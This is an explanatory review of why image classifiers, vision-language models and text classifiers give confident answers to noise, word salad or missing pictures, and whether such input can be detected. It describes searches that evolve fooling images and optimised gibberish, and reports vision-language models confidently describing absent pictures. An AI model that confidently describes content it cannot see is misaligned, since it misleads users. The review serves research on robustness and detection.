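# Confident responses to meaningless input: what image classifiers teach about language models, and whether such input can be detected

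## What it means for an input to lie outside the training data

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. A large language model predicts how a text continues, and a chatbot is usually such a model with further training in answering people. Both classifiers and language models are neural networks. They learn from examples and then compute an output for any input in the right format, even a grid of random pixels or a string of random word fragments. Image classifiers sometimes label pictures of noise with near certainty. To judge whether language models do something comparable with meaningless text, and whether software could catch such text before a model processes it, we first need to know where a model's probabilities come from and what counts as unlike the training data.

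### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a typical classifier produces one raw score, or *logit*, for each category. Scores can be negative and have no fixed scale. The *softmax* function turns them into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

Suppose a classifier has only three outputs, dog, cat and horse, and gives a picture the scores 2, 1 and 0 respectively. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of 0.67 for dog, 0.24 for cat and 0.09 for horse. The classifier's *confidence*, the probability of its top output, is 0.67. With scores of 10, 5 and 0, the order stays the same but the confidence rises to 0.993.

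The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of −8, −9 and −10 give exactly the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. A picture that scores badly on every category can therefore get as high a probability for "dog" as one that scores well. The probabilities for dog, cat and horse must also add up to one, whatever the picture shows. This design assumes that test data come from the same distribution as training data, which *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls the closed-set assumption.

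A language model does the same calculation over a much longer list. It splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and its vocabulary holds tens of thousands of them. For each position, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of the prefix "So long and thanks for", after which "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete.

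A language model can also use next-token prediction to label text. In another example from Jurafsky and Martin, the prompt asks for the sentiment of the sentence "I like Jackie Chan", and the program compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. Used this way, the model is a two-category classifier, so it has to choose one of the two words. A model that generates text freely can respond in other ways, such as "I don't understand your message". Results from label prediction therefore may not apply to text generation.

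Two quantities can be calculated from next-token probabilities. The *surprisal* of a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With natural logarithms, "all" in the example above has a surprisal of 0.82 and "that" has a surprisal of 2.53. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the average surprisal over a text. If a model gives every token in a passage a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4, the same as for a choice among four equally likely options each time. Calvin University's *Logits and Perplexity in Causal Language Models*, a teaching notebook, has students use perplexity to compare how surprising different texts are to a model. Both quantities describe the text a model reads, not how sure it is about what to write next. Even after a very surprising passage, a model can give one next token a very high probability.

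### How little of the space is text

Mistral 7B, an open model from 2023, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, which allows 32,000²⁰, or roughly 1.3 × 10⁹⁰, different 20-token sequences. A generous guess is that 100 different tokens would continue the text sensibly at every position. In that case 10⁴⁰ of the sequences would be readable, or about one in 10⁵⁰. Even with 1,000 sensible continuations at each position, only about one in 10³⁰ would be readable, so 20 tokens drawn at random will practically never form a sentence.

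Training data cover a far smaller set still. Ten trillion tokens of text contain at most ten trillion (10¹³) stretches of 20 tokens, so nearly every readable sequence of that length is absent from the training data. Language models routinely handle such sequences well. "My dentist keeps her spare violin in the freezer behind the peas" is probably a new sentence, but it is ordinary English. An input's strangeness therefore depends on how far it lies from the region that the training data occupy, not on whether it is new.

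Machine-learning researchers often describe that region as a *manifold*, a shape that looks flat from close up and has the same number of dimensions everywhere. A curved sheet of paper, for example, is a two-dimensional surface in a three-dimensional room. *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) gives the usual picture for language, in which a 768-dimensional space contains an astronomical number of vectors, but those that correspond to meaningful utterances lie on a winding surface of far fewer dimensions. In this picture, an *off-manifold* input is a point that does not lie on that surface.

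For text, the picture is only an approximation. The clearest evidence concerns *token embeddings*, the lists of numbers by which a model represents each vocabulary entry before any processing. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, tested whether these vectors could lie on a smooth manifold of low curvature. They draw a ball around one token's vector, enlarge it, and count how many other tokens fall inside. Doubling the radius multiplies the count by four in two dimensions and by eight in three, so the slope of a plot of the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the radius gives the local dimension. Around the token "#" in GPT-2, a model from 2019 whose embeddings have 768 dimensions, the slope is about 53. If the slope at some token changes by a statistically significant amount as the ball grows, the neighbourhood of that token does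 not fit the hypothesis.

The test rejected the manifold hypothesis at 68 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, at 54 of 50,254 in Pythia 6.9B, and at 40 and 33 of 32,016 in Mistral 7B and Llemma 7B. The study's threshold of one in a thousand would flag about 50 of 50,000 tokens by chance, so such small counts need care. However, Robinson and colleagues report that their p-values allow for multiple testing, and the smallest p-value in each model stays below 0.01 even when multiplied by the size of the vocabulary. The spread of local dimensions is at least as strong evidence against the hypothesis. A manifold has the same dimension throughout, but in GPT-2, at small radii, a quarter of the tokens have an estimated dimension of 20 or less and another quarter 531 or more. A looser hypothesis, which lets the slope fall but never rise as the ball grows, also failed in all the models except Pythia.

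Rejection does not show what shape the embeddings have instead, and a manifold with very sharp curves could produce the same result. The tokens that lead to rejection include ordinary words such as "playground", "juvenile" and "Disney". Robinson and colleagues predict that prompts containing such tokens will produce less stable replies, but they base this on a mathematical argument about generic networks and did not test it.

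Researchers have not agreed on a replacement for the smooth-manifold assumption. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) still assumes a smooth manifold at every layer, including the token embeddings. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) proposes small patches that are each close to a manifold or to a few manifolds joined together. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) assumes only enough local regularity to sort prompts into neighbourhoods. This disagreement matters less for meaningless input than it might seem, because calling an input "off-manifold" requires the occupied region to be tiny, which the counting argument establishes, but not smooth. Smoothness does matter for a detector that measures distance from the region, since distances near a kink or a change of dimension may be a poor indicator of meaning.

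### Neighbouring problems

*Out-of-distribution* (OOD) input is the wider category, which covers any input drawn from a different source than the training data. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) divides it into two kinds. Under *covariate shift*, the inputs look different but the right labels stay the same, as when a classifier trained on dogs in front of grass is shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. Under *semantic shift*, the relation between inputs and labels changes, as when a classifier trained only on dogs and cats is shown a fox. Off-manifold input is the extreme case of OOD input because, unlike the pictures of the dog and the fox, it contains nothing a person could name.

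Even the ordinary case is hard to define for language models, because their training data include so much of what people have written. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by using training data with a known boundary. It trains a character-level model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, and then adds typos to the test stories. Typos are out of distribution for that model but plainly not for a commercial chatbot, so whether a string is out of distribution depends on the model.

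*Adversarial examples* differ from fooling images, which mean nothing to people. An adversarial example is a normal input, such as a photograph of a dog, altered so slightly that people still see a dog but the classifier gives a different answer.

Unanswerable questions are at the other end. "What did Napoleon eat for lunch on his ninth birthday?" is good English, but probably no record of the meal exists. A model that invents a menu makes a factual error, and no measure of how strange the text looks would have helped predict it.

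### Kinds of meaningless or unreadable text

Experiments on language models use several kinds of strange text, and a result for one kind may not hold for another. The examples here are invented, except for the under-trained token, which is a real entry in GPT-2's vocabulary.

| Kind of input | Example | What is unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | ucht Vel playground }^{- otally 1990 | Vocabulary entries drawn by chance |
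| Word salad | ladder of yesterday the borrowed under seven | Real words in an order that destroys the meaning |
| Optimised gibberish | }] harbour Useful::yet ,planet so | Looks random, but a search selected it for its effect on a model |
| Under-trained token | SolidGoldMagikarp | A vocabulary entry that was rare or absent in training |
| Encoded or misspelt text | SGVsbG8gd29ybGQ= | Has a meaning, here "Hello world" in the Base64 code |
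| Fluent nonsense | How many corners does a triangular Wednesday lose when it rains? | Good grammar, no meaning |

Random tokens and optimised gibberish can look identical, but they are produced differently. A random string is drawn without using a model, while an optimised string comes from a search, perhaps of thousands of trials, that measures how strongly a particular model responds to each candidate and keeps what works. A strong response to an optimised string shows that such strings exist, but not how often the model would respond that way to gibberish that wasn't selected for its effect. Only tests with random input can measure that rate.

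A filter based only on surface features is likely to block encoded text such as the Base64 string, which looks like noise but carries a meaningful message. It is also likely to let through fluent nonsense such as the question about Wednesday, which is meaningless but uses common words in a common pattern.

### Three things "confident" can mean

For an image classifier, confidence is a single number. For a language model the word covers at least three different things.

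Confidence can mean that the distribution over labels, or over the next token, has a high peak. For a language model, this is the closest counterpart to a classifier's confidence, but in free text the peak may concern something trivial, such as how to begin an answer. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, measured the probability of the first word in answers to school mathematics problems. Gemma4-31B-it, a chat-tuned model, gave its most likely first word an average probability of 99.5%. Kim and No then forced the model to begin with the twentieth most likely word, which had a probability of about three in ten million, and continue from there. Accuracy fell only from 96.66% to 96.63%.

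A second meaning is that the whole reply has a high probability. This is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks with length. A reply of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a probability of about 0.006. Different wordings of the same answer also split the probability between them. In an example from *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), a model asked for the capital of France assigns 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London", so the two wordings that mean Paris have a combined probability of 0.9. The paper proposes sampling several replies, grouping those that mean the same and adding up the probabilities within each group.

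The third meaning is an assured tone. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) divides this into hedging words such as "perhaps", confidence stated as a number, and *abstention*, where the model declines to answer.

A chatbot that receives a line of random tokens might answer, "It looks like your message got scrambled. Could you send it again?" The first token, "It", may have had a probability close to one, but the exact reply had a tiny probability because the same request could have been worded in hundreds of ways. The chatbot sounds calm and sure while admitting that the input made no sense. A study that recorded only the first token's probability would count this as a confident response to gibberish. If the chatbot instead answered, "The code is definitely 7," its tone would be emphatic, but the digit might have had a probability of 0.15, barely higher than the alternatives.

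Measurements on ordinary questions suggest that such gaps are common. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 open models to rate their own answers from 0 to 10. On eight classification tasks, they compared the ratings with the probabilities the models gave to the chosen options. The average correlation across individual questions was 0.135. Models with instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, tended to score near the top of both scales, which left little variation to correlate. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that stated confidence exceeded average token probability by 25 to 60 percentage points, with the worst failures where accuracy was low and the first-token distribution was spread out.

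Token probability also changes with the prompt, so it is not a fixed reference point. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer constant and changed only the text before it. Averaged over five models and four sets of questions, the probability score of the same answers rose from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. *My Answer is C* (2024) had already found that the option with the highest first-token probability often differed from the one the model chose in its written answer. All these studies used meaningful questions, so they show that the three kinds of confidence can differ, but not how each behaves on gibberish.

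### Scoring a detector

A detector of strange input usually gives each input a score. One measure of how well the scores work is *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen out-of-distribution input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose the score is perplexity, and three normal messages get 12, 20 and 90 while two pieces of gibberish get 80 and 4,000. The gibberish scores higher in five of the six pairs of one normal message and one piece of gibberish, so the AUROC is 0.83.

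AUROC does not determine which threshold to use. A threshold of 50 catches both pieces of gibberish but also flags the normal message at 90, so the *false alarm rate*, the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged, is one in three. A threshold of 100 causes no false alarms but misses one piece of gibberish. In practice, normal messages vastly outnumber meaningless ones, so even a low false alarm rate can produce many false alarms. At a rate of 1%, a service that handles a million normal messages a day would wrongly flag 10,000 of them.

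## How image classifiers become certain about noise

The best-known demonstration that a classifier can be certain about a meaningless picture is *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014). Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune tested two networks that were standard at the time. AlexNet sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs, and the copy they used misclassified 42.6% of test photographs. LeNet reads handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with an error rate of 0.94%. Both networks gave probabilities above 99% to pictures that no person could recognise. The researchers found these pictures through a long search rather than generating them at random.

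### Searching for pictures that fool a network

The search used an evolutionary algorithm that stores, for each category, the picture to which the network has so far given the highest probability. It repeatedly picks a stored picture, alters it at random and runs the result through the network. If the altered picture scores higher in any category than the picture stored there, it replaces that picture. The algorithm doesn't consider whether a picture looks like the category to a person.

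Nguyen and colleagues encoded pictures in two ways. In the *direct encoding*, every pixel has its own numbers, which start as uniform random noise and mutate independently, so the results look like television static. In the *indirect encoding*, a small network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. A change to the network alters the whole picture, which produces symmetry and repeated motifs. Visitors to a website had already used this encoding to breed recognisable pictures by choosing the ones they liked.

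With either encoding, LeNet's median confidence reached 99.99% within 200 generations. AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence over the 1,000 categories was 21.59%, although the search reached 99% or more in 45 of them. That median is still far above the 0.1% that each category would get if the network spread its probability evenly. With patterned images, AlexNet's median confidence reached 88.11% after only 5,000 generations, similar to its confidence on natural photographs.

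Many patterned images contain features of the category the network assigns them. The "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. In many images, deleting some copies of a repeated motif slightly lowered the network's confidence. Nguyen and colleagues infer that the network learns local features more than the overall structure of objects, since a real photograph rarely contains a dozen copies of the same part. The search had the least success with dogs and cats, possibly because ImageNet has many breeds of each. A dog-like motif would raise the scores of several breeds together, and softmax would then divide the probability among them.

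Some fooling images also worked on networks that had played no part in the search. Two copies of the ImageNet network that differed only in their random starting weights agreed on the label for 64.4% of the images, and for 6.1% both were at least 99% confident in that label. AlexNet gave the intended label to 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, a network with a different design, and GoogLeNet did so for 17.3% of AlexNet's. Agreement by chance would be about 0.1%. When the search used the average of three networks, it still found images with a mean confidence of 90% or more for 231 categories.

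### Later networks and longer searches

In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the experiment on AlexNet and two later networks, ResNet-50 (a convolutional network from 2015) and ViT-B/16 (a transformer from 2020). They also tried a simpler search that starts from a black picture and repeatedly gives a random pixel a random value in one colour channel, keeping each change only if it raises the confidence in the target category. The resulting pictures are nearly empty, with a median of 1.25% to 3.62% of pixels changed, depending on the network.

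| Network | Static, 8,000 trials per category | Static, 50,000 trials | Sparse dots, 50,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 25.89% | 99.91% | 96.85% |
| ResNet-50 | 28.67% | 79.51% | 98.02% |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.08% | 99.49% | 99.61% |

*Median confidence in the target category, from Gupta and colleagues.*

AlexNet therefore seemed resistant to static in 2014 mostly because the search was too short. Newer designs were not consistently safer, since the transformer was the easiest of the three to fool with static and ResNet-50 was the hardest.

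Retraining on fooling images had mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues added a "fooling image" category to the training data, trained a new network and ran the search again. On MNIST this did not help, even after 15 rounds. On ImageNet, the median confidence for patterned images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But when they showed the retrained network 70 recognisable pictures that website visitors had bred with the same encoding, it classified 45 as fooling images. It had at least partly learned the style of the encoding, which does not reliably indicate whether a picture is meaningful.

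Retraining helped much less in Gupta and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because they retrained only the final layer. On AlexNet, the median for patterned images fell only from 90.81% to 83.97%. The sparse-dot search, with three times as many trials, still reached medians between 97% and 99.99% on all three retrained networks. Retraining clearly succeeded only for ResNet-50 on static, where the median fell from 79.51% to 2.60%.

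### Labels without a measure of familiarity

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the effect to what classifiers learn. A classifier is a *discriminative* model, meaning it estimates p(y|x), the probability of label y given picture x. To separate cats from dogs, it needs a boundary that divides all possible pictures into a cat side and a dog side. The cat side may be vastly larger than the region that cat photographs occupy. A picture deep inside the cat side can get a probability near one for "cat" even if it is far from any cat photograph.

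A generative model of pictures and labels also estimates p(x), the probability of the picture. Static should have a very low p(x), so a system could ignore the label no matter how high p(y|x) was. Nguyen and colleagues could not test this because the generative models of 2014 did not scale to ImageNet. Later generative models sometimes gave high probability to pictures unrelated to their training data.

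### Why scaling up an input makes a network certain

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) considers networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive numbers unchanged. It proves that if you multiply almost any input by larger and larger numbers, the network's confidence in some class approaches 1.

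The proof starts from the fact that, for any fixed pattern of units that are on and off, the network computes a linear function plus a constant. Each pattern holds within a region with flat sides, and there are finitely many such regions. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never return to it. The points αx lie on a straight line, so they must all fall in a single region once α is large enough.

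Second, within that last region, the score of class k is α(v_k·x) + a_k, where the vector v_k and the constant a_k do not depend on α. As α increases, the class with the largest v_k·x eventually has the highest score, and its lead over every other class grows linearly with α.

Finally, softmax turns this lead into a probability. The leading class gets 1 / (1 + Σ e^(−lead)), where the sum runs over the other classes. Every term in the sum shrinks towards zero as the lead grows, so the probability tends to 1. The argument fails only if two classes tie for the largest v_k·x, so the theorem assumes that no two classes have identical vectors and covers only "almost any" input.

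A tiny network shows the steps at work. It takes two brightness values, u and v, and has two classes. The cat score is max(0, u − v) and the dog score is max(0, 2 − u). Start at u = 1, v = 0.5 and scale up:

| α | Input (u, v) | Cat score | Dog score | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 4 | (4, 2) | 2 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 10 | (10, 5) | 5 | 0 | 0.993 |
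| 20 | (20, 10) | 10 | 0 | 0.99995 |

From α = 2 onwards, the dog unit stays off and the cat's lead grows by half a point for each unit of α. Dividing all scores by a constant is a common way to soften overconfident probabilities, but the classifier still reaches the same confidence at a larger α.

Brightness has a maximum, so real pictures cannot be scaled up without limit, and Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem therefore does not directly apply to images. To test the idea in practice, they multiplied random noise until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. They then lowered every value above the maximum to the maximum. Across four training sets, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting pictures still got more than 95% confidence. When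 uniform noise is multiplied by 8 and cut off like this, about seven in eight of its values are at the maximum, so the pictures are mostly white with darker specks.

The theorem has another limit that matters for newer networks. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) note in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalisation, a step that rescales a network's internal values, keeps the scores bounded, so a network with this step cannot approach certainty merely because its input grows. Most transformers have it, including ViT-B/16, the easiest network to fool with static in the 2025 experiments, so the theorem cannot fully explain fooling images. Bounded scores can still be large enough for near-certainty. With 1,000 categories, a score 11.5 points above all the others gives 99% confidence.

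### Remedies

One option is a radial basis function network, which computes scores from the distance between an input and each training example. Hein and colleagues prove that such a network gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes when an input is far from the training data. They found no equivalent result for ordinary neural networks, so they changed the training instead. Their first method adds noise pictures to the training data and penalises confidence on them. Their second also searches near each noise picture for the variant with the highest confidence and penalises confidence on that variant.

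On CIFAR-10, a normally trained network had an average confidence of 82.5% on noise, and both methods reduced this to 10%, the lowest possible value with ten classes. When Hein and colleagues then searched near the noise pictures, average confidence rose to 98.5% with the first method but only to 11.2% with the second. Accuracy on normal pictures did not suffer. The stronger training did not help on photographs from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with other categories, where average confidence was 76.4% both before and after. The theorem still held for the retrained network, although the median scaling factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

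Rashid and colleagues add an extra class for unfamiliar input. The ordinary scores are weighted sums of the network's last internal values, whereas the extra score is a weighted sum of their squares, with positive weights. If the internal values grow without limit, the extra score outgrows the others. Rashid and colleagues prove that, as an input is scaled up, no original class can approach a probability of 1, and that in ReLU networks the extra class becomes the most probable for almost every input.

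In the cat-and-dog network, the extra score could be 0.1 times the sum of the squared scores, minus 3. At α = 20, the extra score is 7 and the cat score is 10, so "cat" still has a probability of 0.95. At α = 40, the extra score is 37 and the cat score is 20, so the probability of "cat" is about four in a hundred million. The extra score overtakes the cat score at roughly α = 25. The guarantee holds only when α is large enough, so it does not cover static within the normal brightness range. For input closer to the training images, Rashid and colleagues train the extra class on a separate collection of unfamiliar pictures, so how well it detects such input depends on those pictures.

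### Confidence usually falls on unfamiliar pictures

Classifiers were less certain about noise in experiments that didn't use a search. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a small digit classifier had an average confidence of 91% on Gaussian noise, in which each pixel value comes from a bell curve. That is high for images containing no digit, but the classifier was usually more confident about real digits, and its confidence distinguished them from noise with an AUROC of 0.90. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the average confidence on noise was 77% and the AUROC was 0.97.

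These results complicate the discriminative explanation. Salehi and colleagues observe that the baseline showed p(y|x) alone can help identify unfamiliar input, without a model of p(x). A network with no explicit measure of familiarity still tends to produce flatter probabilities when the input is unfamiliar.

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) propose more generally that as inputs become less like the training data, predictions tend to drift towards the best constant guess, the single answer that would minimise average training error if the network had to ignore its input. For a standard classifier, this guess gives each label a probability equal to its frequency in the training data, so ten equally common categories would get 10% each.

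They tested the rule on eight datasets, with both convolutional networks and transformers. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a separate model to tell it apart from the training data. The easier the two sets were to tell apart, the closer the original network's predictions generally were to the constant guess.

Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to a signal that shrinks from layer to layer. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds constants called biases. Training pictures produce internal values that line up with the directions to which the weights respond most strongly. The values from unfamiliar pictures line up less well, so their signal weakens until the biases largely determine the output. When Kang and colleagues set the signal at a late layer to zero, the output closely resembled the best constant guess.

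As pictures get noisier, a network drifts towards a response that depends on its training. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict rewards: +1 for naming the right category, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common categories, always naming the same one gives an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so the best constant choice is to abstain. The network abstained more often as they added noise to the pictures. A standard classifier never learns the value of abstaining, and it kept choosing categories even as its probabilities flattened.

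The rule has exceptions. Kang and colleagues added impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, to photographs given to a network that estimated people's ages. Its predictions moved away from the constant guess toward higher ages, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Deliberately altered digits also broke the rule, because they produced larger internal signals than normal digits.

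### Random noise and searched noise

That last exception suggests how to reconcile the two sets of findings. A random picture usually lines up poorly with a network's weights. A search finds pictures that line up well, either by trying thousands of them or by calculating which pixel changes will improve the match. Hein and colleagues offer the clearest comparison because they tested the same networks on noise before and after a search. They made the noise by shuffling the pixels of training pictures or drawing values at random, then blurring the result and stretching its contrast. The search could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

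| Training data | Average confidence on normal test pictures | On random noise | On searched noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.1% | 46.3% | 100.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 98.0% | 72.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 94.9% | 82.5% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 75.1% | 61.4% | 100.0% |

Every network's average confidence was lower on random noise than on normal pictures, and higher on searched noise. As a detector of searched noise, confidence had an AUROC of at most 0.035, meaning it was almost always higher on the noise than on real pictures. Searched noise shows what an attacker could achieve, but random noise is the better guide to corrupted or accidental input.

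Even so, random noise does not produce a nearly even spread of probabilities. The CIFAR-10 network's 82.5% confidence on noise is much closer to its confidence on photographs than to the 10% that an even spread would give. Confidence also varies with the network and the type of noise. One of the two digit classifiers was 91% confident on Gaussian noise, while the other was 46.3% confident on blurred noise. Noise can even activate internal features that correspond to recognisable concepts in natural pictures, as *From Noise to Narrative* (2025) found by feeding Gaussian noise to OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, a transformer that turns pictures into vectors.

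Searches for images that fool classifiers still work in 2026, though the networks tested are mostly old designs. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) took photographs that a network labelled correctly and altered them heavily in ways that kept the label the same. On CIFAR-10, the pictures turned into colour noise, but the network still gave the original label with about 100% confidence. A second network, not used in the search, recognised 48.5% of them, so some of the original content had survived. It recognised only about 15% when Borji instead added random noise of the same size to the photographs. Five volunteers did worse than the original network on the altered pictures, but five is too few to measure the gap between people and the network precisely.

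### Vision-language models

Vision-language models take pictures and text as input and reply in text, so they can say that a picture is unreadable. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven open models do. They asked the models yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture, after blending the picture with 75% random noise or removing it. In a separate test, they also allowed the answer "unknown".

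| Model | Accuracy, clean picture | Accuracy, 75% noise | Accuracy, no picture | "Unknown", 75% noise | "Unknown", no picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 60% | 50% | 81% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 94% | 54% | 57% | 78% | 0% |
| Molmo-7B | 95% | 75% | 51% | 16% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 95% | 65% | 50% | 3% | 0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 98% | 71% | 50% | 1% | 11% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97% | 71% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
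| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94% | 72% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The two models that chose "unknown" most often on noisy pictures were also the two least accurate on them. Most of the others still answered about seven questions in ten correctly, so a definite answer was often reasonable. Their definite answers without a picture are harder to defend, because they did no better than chance and almost never chose "unknown". The probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close together in that condition. The models' confidence in the label had fallen, much as Kang and colleagues' rule would predict, but their answers did not show this.

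Larger commercial models also answer questions about pictures that are not there. *MIRAGE* (2026) removed the pictures from visual questions and counted how often models described them anyway without expressing doubt. All the frontier models it tested did this at high rates, and most did so 90% to 100% of the time when given instructions typical of standard evaluations. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) attributes this to training data in which a picture is never missing. A model can often guess the answer from the question alone, and nothing in training teaches it to report an absent picture. This resembles the best constant guess, except that the guess depends on the question. A missing picture is not noise, however, and a model can treat the two very differently, as Qwen3-VL-32B's 0% and 81% show.

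There is less evidence on heavy noise itself, and most of it consists of single examples. In *Know What You do not Know* (2025), the 2023 model GPT-4V answered a question about a photograph correctly, then gave confused answers as Gaussian noise increased, and finally declined to answer because it could see only multicoloured noise. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), Llama-3.2-11B kept answering "Yes" when asked whether a picture contained a grey sphere, even at 100% noise, while Qwen3-VL-8B switched to "No" at lower noise levels.

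Stated confidence also varies between models from different developers. *Know When to Zoom* (2026) examined questions that models could answer from enlarged sections of a photograph but not from the full photograph, where the necessary detail was probably lost. In about half of these cases, both Claude and Gemini models answered that they could not tell. Every wrong answer from the Gemini models came with a confidence rating of at least 70 out of 100, so 43% to 48% of all these cases ended in a confident error, compared with 5% to 9% for Claude models. The models write these ratings as part of their replies, so the ratings cannot be compared directly with a classifier's 99%. None of these studies searched for noise that a vision-language model would confidently describe as an object, so they do not show whether the 2014 result applies to models that can decline to answer.

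## Text classifiers and reward models given gibberish

The language systems most like image classifiers output a label or a single number. A text classifier divides probability among a fixed set of labels, as an image classifier does. A reward model scores a reply to a given prompt, and developers use these scores to train chatbots. Researchers have tested both on text that means nothing to people.

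### Word salad with a confident label

Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, destroyed the meaning of sentences that a classifier could label. Their main model was RoBERTa-base, a 2019 network trained first to fill in missing words and then to perform one labelling task. They used five datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the classifier decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In QQP and MRPC, it decides whether two texts mean the same thing. In SST-2, it labels a sentence from a film review as positive or negative.

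Each of the nine transformations altered a single text. Four relied on an estimate of which words mattered most to the classifier, based on how strongly its output responded to each word. Three crowd workers judged each of 900 transformed sentences and 900 originals to check that the transformed sentences were meaningless. By majority vote, they called 7.8% of the originals invalid.

| Transformation | Judged invalid by people | Label kept (MNLI) | Average confidence in the label (MNLI) |
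|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the words alphabetically | 94.1% | 79.1% | 94.9% |
| Reverse their order | 95.6% | 76.9% | 94.2% |
| Shuffle them | 94.2% | 79.4% | 94.9% |
| Copy the other text and sort it | 95.4% | 90.5%* | 98.0% |
| Replace the less important half with random tokens | 91.2% | 63.0% | 94.8% |
| Replace that half with repeats of important words | 100% | 49.7% | 90.5% |
| Drop that half | 85.8% | 69.4% | 94.0% |
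| Copy only the most important word of the other text | 100% | 80.4%* | 94.9% |
| Generate text with a crude translation system | 79.9% | 57.0% | 95.1% |

*From Gupta and colleagues. In the two rows with an asterisk there is no original label to keep, so the figure is the share labelled "entailment".*

On normal MNLI pairs, RoBERTa had an accuracy of 87.3% and an average confidence of 98.3%. After the words were shuffled, it gave the same label in 79.4% of cases, compared with the 33.3% expected from choosing randomly among three labels, and its confidence fell by only about three points. In one example, it was 99% confident that a premise entailed "Making certain distinctions is imperative in looking back on the past", and still 97% confident when the hypothesis read "back certain distinctions imperative in is looking making on past the". On the other four datasets, it kept between 80% and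 88% of its labels after shuffling.

Ten other models, including older recurrent networks that read words in sequence, gave similar results. Averaged over the transformations, they kept 67% to 76% of their MNLI labels. Larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa kept slightly more than smaller ones.

### Evidence that survives shuffling

Gupta and colleagues argue that no label fits a meaningless input, so a reliable classifier should choose at random and with low confidence. But a shuffled sentence keeps all its words, so a scrambled film review that contains "dreadful" and "boring" is probably still negative.

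Inference datasets contain similar clues. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on only the hypothesis, treated mostly as an unordered collection of words. It chose the right label for 67% of SNLI pairs and about 53% of MNLI pairs, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label. The people who wrote the hypotheses often used words such as "nobody" for contradictions and longer sentences for the neutral label, and both clues remain when the words are shuffled. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar clues in datasets written by language models.

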